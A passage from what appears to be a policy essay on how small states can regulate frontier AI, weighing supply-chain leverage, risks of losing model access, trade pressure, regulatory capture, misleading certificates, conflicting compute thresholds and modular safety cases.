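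Winter-Levy and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put supply-chain leverage first, arguing that control of something frontier AI needs is valuable in almost every future they consider. Few small states control such an input, and it may not be enough for those that do. For *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, and concluded that it gives the Netherlands little leverage in isolation. The Carnegie strategy also aims mainly to keep access to AI, and a government that used its leverage to demand safer models would have less left to protect that access.

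Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, goes further and argues that trying to regulate American development from abroad is harmful. He expects developers to ask Washington for help whenever a foreign rule becomes burdensome. He also thinks that safety campaigners lose credibility at home when they ask a country to spend its influence on a global cause. He wants campaigners to work instead on defences against misuse and on the economic effects of AI. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, similarly see adopting frontier AI as the race that countries outside the United States and China can compete in.

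Leicht made his argument before the summer's incidents, which have made governments more willing to act. His doubts about enforcement still apply to small states, since none has forced a foreign developer to change how it builds a frontier model. But an incident register or a rule for local hospitals isn't meant to control American development, and would fit his agenda fairly well. His objections are strongest against a ban or a costly testing rule that one small state adopts alone.

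### Risks and possible safeguards

A country with a strict rule could lose access to useful models. No frontier developer is known to have left a small market over an AI safety law, but there have been few such laws. The US government can also cut off access for its own reasons, as it did in June 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that countries keep enough choice and portability to avoid complete dependence on anyone. For example, a hospital could buy software that works with several models. Shareef warns that a small state may have only two credible suppliers, so a law should also give hospitals time before they have to switch.

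Trade pressure is a second danger. CSIS describes how the federal government has opposed American states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, although there is no known case of it threatening a small country over such a law. Palau's experience is a warning, because its first constitution, in force from 1981, barred nuclear weapons unless three quarters of voters agreed. Voters repeatedly supported an agreement with the United States that included aid and military access, but by less than that margin, which held it up. In 1992 Palau lowered the requirement to a simple majority, and the agreement passed the next year. A government is less exposed to such pressure if it copies duties that the EU or California already imposes, applies them to companies from every country and acts with partners.

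A company can also gain influence by becoming indispensable. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that countries could offer an AI company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for access to its best models. A regulator would then find it hard to suspend that company's product. Even Delaware, which obtained safety conditions from OpenAI, depends on corporate fees. A small government can reduce this risk by publishing its contracts with developers, keeping the regulator separate from the agency that attracts investment, and having foreign evaluators do the tests. These measures help little if one company funds a large part of the budget.

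Certificates can mislead people if nobody has tested for the dangers that matter. Malta's 2019 scheme audited systems against the applicant's own description. More widely, Schwab and colleagues found that organisations mainly assess themselves in most of the jurisdictions they studied that have evaluation rules. A certificate should therefore name the version tested, the evaluators and the dangers they did not examine, and it should expire when the developer changes the model substantially. These terms would make the certificate less attractive as advertising, so fewer companies might want one.

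More laws also make conflicts between them more likely. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOPs, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs therefore normally has extra duties in the EU, but not the duties of South Korea's top category. If twenty microstates each added a definition, developers would spend more on lawyers without necessarily doing more tests.

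A small state can avoid most of this by adopting a larger jurisdiction's threshold and accepting the same documents. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests another partial solution for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. Developers would build safety cases from modules and select the modules each country requires. The paper acknowledges that countries accept different evidence and that evaluators lack standard methods. Until evaluators agree on methods, a regulator that accepts a foreign safety case may be accepting tests it would have rejected at home.
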